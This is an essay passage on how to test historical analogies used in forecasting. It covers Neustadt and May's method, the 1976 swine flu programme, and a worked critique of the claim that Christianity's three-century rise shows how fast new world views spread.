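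When one famous event follows another, a good way to check whether the first caused the second is to look for places that had the supposed cause without the effect. Edward Gibbon, writing in the eighteenth century, counted Christianity among the causes of Rome's decline, but the eastern half of the empire was at least as Christian as the western half and survived for almost another thousand years. Similarly, Italy had presses but remained Catholic, which matters to claims that printing caused the Reformation.

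Correctly estimating how fast a technology will spread is little help in predicting whether its effects will be good or bad. Radio reached most homes in the United States and Germany within about a decade of each other. American commercial stations competed for listeners, while the Nazi government used radio for propaganda. A forecaster who expects AI to spread as fast as radio needs separate evidence about who will control it before claiming who will benefit.

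### Listing likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, offered a simple way to guard against bad analogies. Before using a past case, officials should separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. They should then write down how the two cases are alike and how they differ.

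One of their examples is the American swine flu programme of 1976. A soldier had died at Fort Dix in New Jersey from a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Alarmingly, both viruses infected healthy young adults. But the soldier was the only person who had died, the virus had not spread beyond the base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Preparing a vaccine was sensible, but listing the differences might have persuaded officials to store it until the virus reappeared.

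According to the standard account, which McKay (1997) describes in *Analogy and Argument*, an argument from analogy is only as strong as the relevance of the shared features to the conclusion. Two transitions can share a dozen features that don't affect speed, and a single difference, such as whether a ruler enforces the change, can outweigh them all. Carroll and Sørensen (2024) note that many logicians consider analogy a weak form of argument, even though business strategists use it constantly, and propose using analogy to build better arguments. A forecaster can apply this by using a past case to find a possible cause, then checking whether that cause is present in the new case.

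Many historians object, more fundamentally, that every episode is unique. The Roman Empire had its own laws, families and gods, and nobody can test how the fourth century would have gone without Constantine. The usual reply is that all cases differ in some ways, and that calling one unprecedented already involves comparing it with others. People who plan large projects make the same objection. Litsiou and colleagues describe megaprojects as usually one-off, with no past data available, but Flyvbjerg found that the overruns of supposedly unique railways followed a regular pattern.

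This reply works better for railways than for world history. Comparing dozens of railways can reveal a pattern that none of their planners noticed, but there are too few historical transitions to do the same. The objection is strongest against precise forecasts, such as a date for the next growth mode, and weaker against using a past case only to show that something is possible.

### Eight questions

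These questions cover the errors above and can be put to any claim that uses a past transition as a benchmark:

1. What changed, for which people, and is the claim about pace, scale, the order of events or who gained?
2. What marks the start and the end, and could people at the time have recognised either?
3. How did the forecaster choose the case, and which similar cases failed?
4. How many independent cases are there, and how far apart are they?
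5. How reliable are the figures, and does the conclusion hold if they are wrong?
6. What caused the change, and is the same cause at work in the new case?
7. Which differences should make the new case faster or slower?
8. What evidence would make the forecaster give up the comparison?

The last question is adapted from Neustadt and May, who named it after Russell Alexander, a public-health professor. Alexander asked the government's vaccine advisers in 1976 what new information would change their minds.

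### Three centuries to displace a world view?

A typical claim to check is "Christianity shows that a new world view takes three centuries to displace an old one." The claim is about pace, but "displace" is vague. Three centuries is roughly the time from the crucifixion, around AD 30, to Constantine's conversion in 312. By then, according to Rodney Stark's growth curve, only 14% of the empire was Christian. "World view" is also too broad, since it could include the idea that species evolve, which most British naturalists accepted within about 15 years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. But those naturalists were a small group of specialists who could examine the evidence.

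Choosing AD 40 as the start date depends on hindsight, because no Roman official at the time could have known that Christianity would replace the old gods. The same curve has Christians reaching 1% of the empire in about 228. Counting from then, they reach half in 366, after 138 years, or in 400, after 172 years, on Bart Ehrman's lower estimate. Both figures describe the same transition as the "three centuries", but they are a fairer comparison for a new belief that is already common enough for people to be discussing it.

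Christianity was also chosen as a case because it succeeded. Manichaeism is a good comparison because it began in the same part of the world and had similar ambitions. Its founder, Mani, started preaching in Persian-ruled Mesopotamia around 240. He taught that the world was a struggle between light and darkness, and he meant his religion for all peoples. Within 150 years it had followers from North Africa to Central Asia, including the young Augustine, who later became a Christian bishop and attacked it. Roman and Persian rulers both persecuted it. By 600 it had almost disappeared from the former Roman world.

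Manichaeism had its greatest political success in the 760s, more than five centuries after Mani founded it, when the ruler of the Uyghurs, a Turkic people in what is now Mongolia, adopted it. The Uyghur state fell in 840. The cult of Mithras, popular among Roman soldiers from Britain to Syria, was gone soon after 400. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's gods with a single sun god, and his successors reversed the change within a few years of his death. When these cases are included, the most common outcome is that a new religion never displaces the old one. Nobody knows the success rate, because failed movements leave few records.

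Religions that succeeded spread at widely different speeds. The Pacific societies that Christian missionaries reached took about 30 years on average to become half Christian. Early Islam seems faster only if conquest is counted as conversion. Arab armies took 18 years to conquer the Persian empire, from their entry into Persian-ruled Iraq in 633 to the death of the last Persian king in 651, but most of the empire's people did not become Muslims for generations.

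The historian Richard Bulliet made the best-known estimate of conversion by using medieval biographical dictionaries to find when each family line first took a Muslim name. His curve for Iran passes the halfway mark in the ninth century, roughly two centuries after the conquest. The dictionaries mostly list educated townsmen whose families did convert, so villages probably took longer. Historians' dates for a Muslim majority in Egypt differ by centuries. Islam is a strong counterexample if "displace" means taking power, but if it means changing what most people believe, the difference in speed between Islam in Iran and Christianity in Rome is much smaller than the fast conquests suggest.

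The Roman figures are too poor to give an exact duration, but this weakens the claim only slightly. Moving the date of a Christian majority by 34 years changes the length of the transition, counted from AD 40, by about a tenth. The uncertainty matters more for the later part of the curve, which is the part a forecaster would want to apply to a belief already spreading.

A bigger problem is that the claim leaves out what caused the change. Christianity probably spread through friends and relatives at first, and after 312 it also had the support of nearly every emperor. The claim is therefore no guide to how fast a belief would spread through mass media or under constant government opposition. Modern communications and schools should make a new belief spread faster, but longer lives may slow it down, because people who grew up with the old belief are around for longer.

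Evidence from the twentieth century gives some idea of how much these differences matter. According to the Pew Research Center, the Christian share of the population of sub-Saharan Africa rose from 9% in 1910 to 63% in 2010. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds grew at

r = ln(1.703 / 0.099) / 10 ≈ 0.28 per decade,

compared with 0.335 for Stark's Rome. Many Africans became Muslims during the same period, so the ceiling was probably lower. With a ceiling of 70%, r is 0.41. Either way, Christianity spread at about the Roman pace in a century that had printing and radio, and for half of which European governments ruled most of the region. This is surprisingly good support for a slow pace in very large populations, though two cases involving the same religion are hardly independent.

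The comparison would be worth abandoning if several large societies had changed their main beliefs within one generation without conquest or compulsion. The Pacific cases don't quite meet that test, because most of the societies were small and colonial powers often backed the missionaries.

A defensible version of the claim is much narrower. Christianity began with perhaps a thousand followers and took more than three centuries to win half the population of the Roman Empire. Its rise from a tenth to a half took between 66 and 100 years, mostly with the emperors' support. A new belief can therefore take several generations to win a majority in a large society. Most new beliefs never do, though one with powerful sponsors can win over a small society much sooner.
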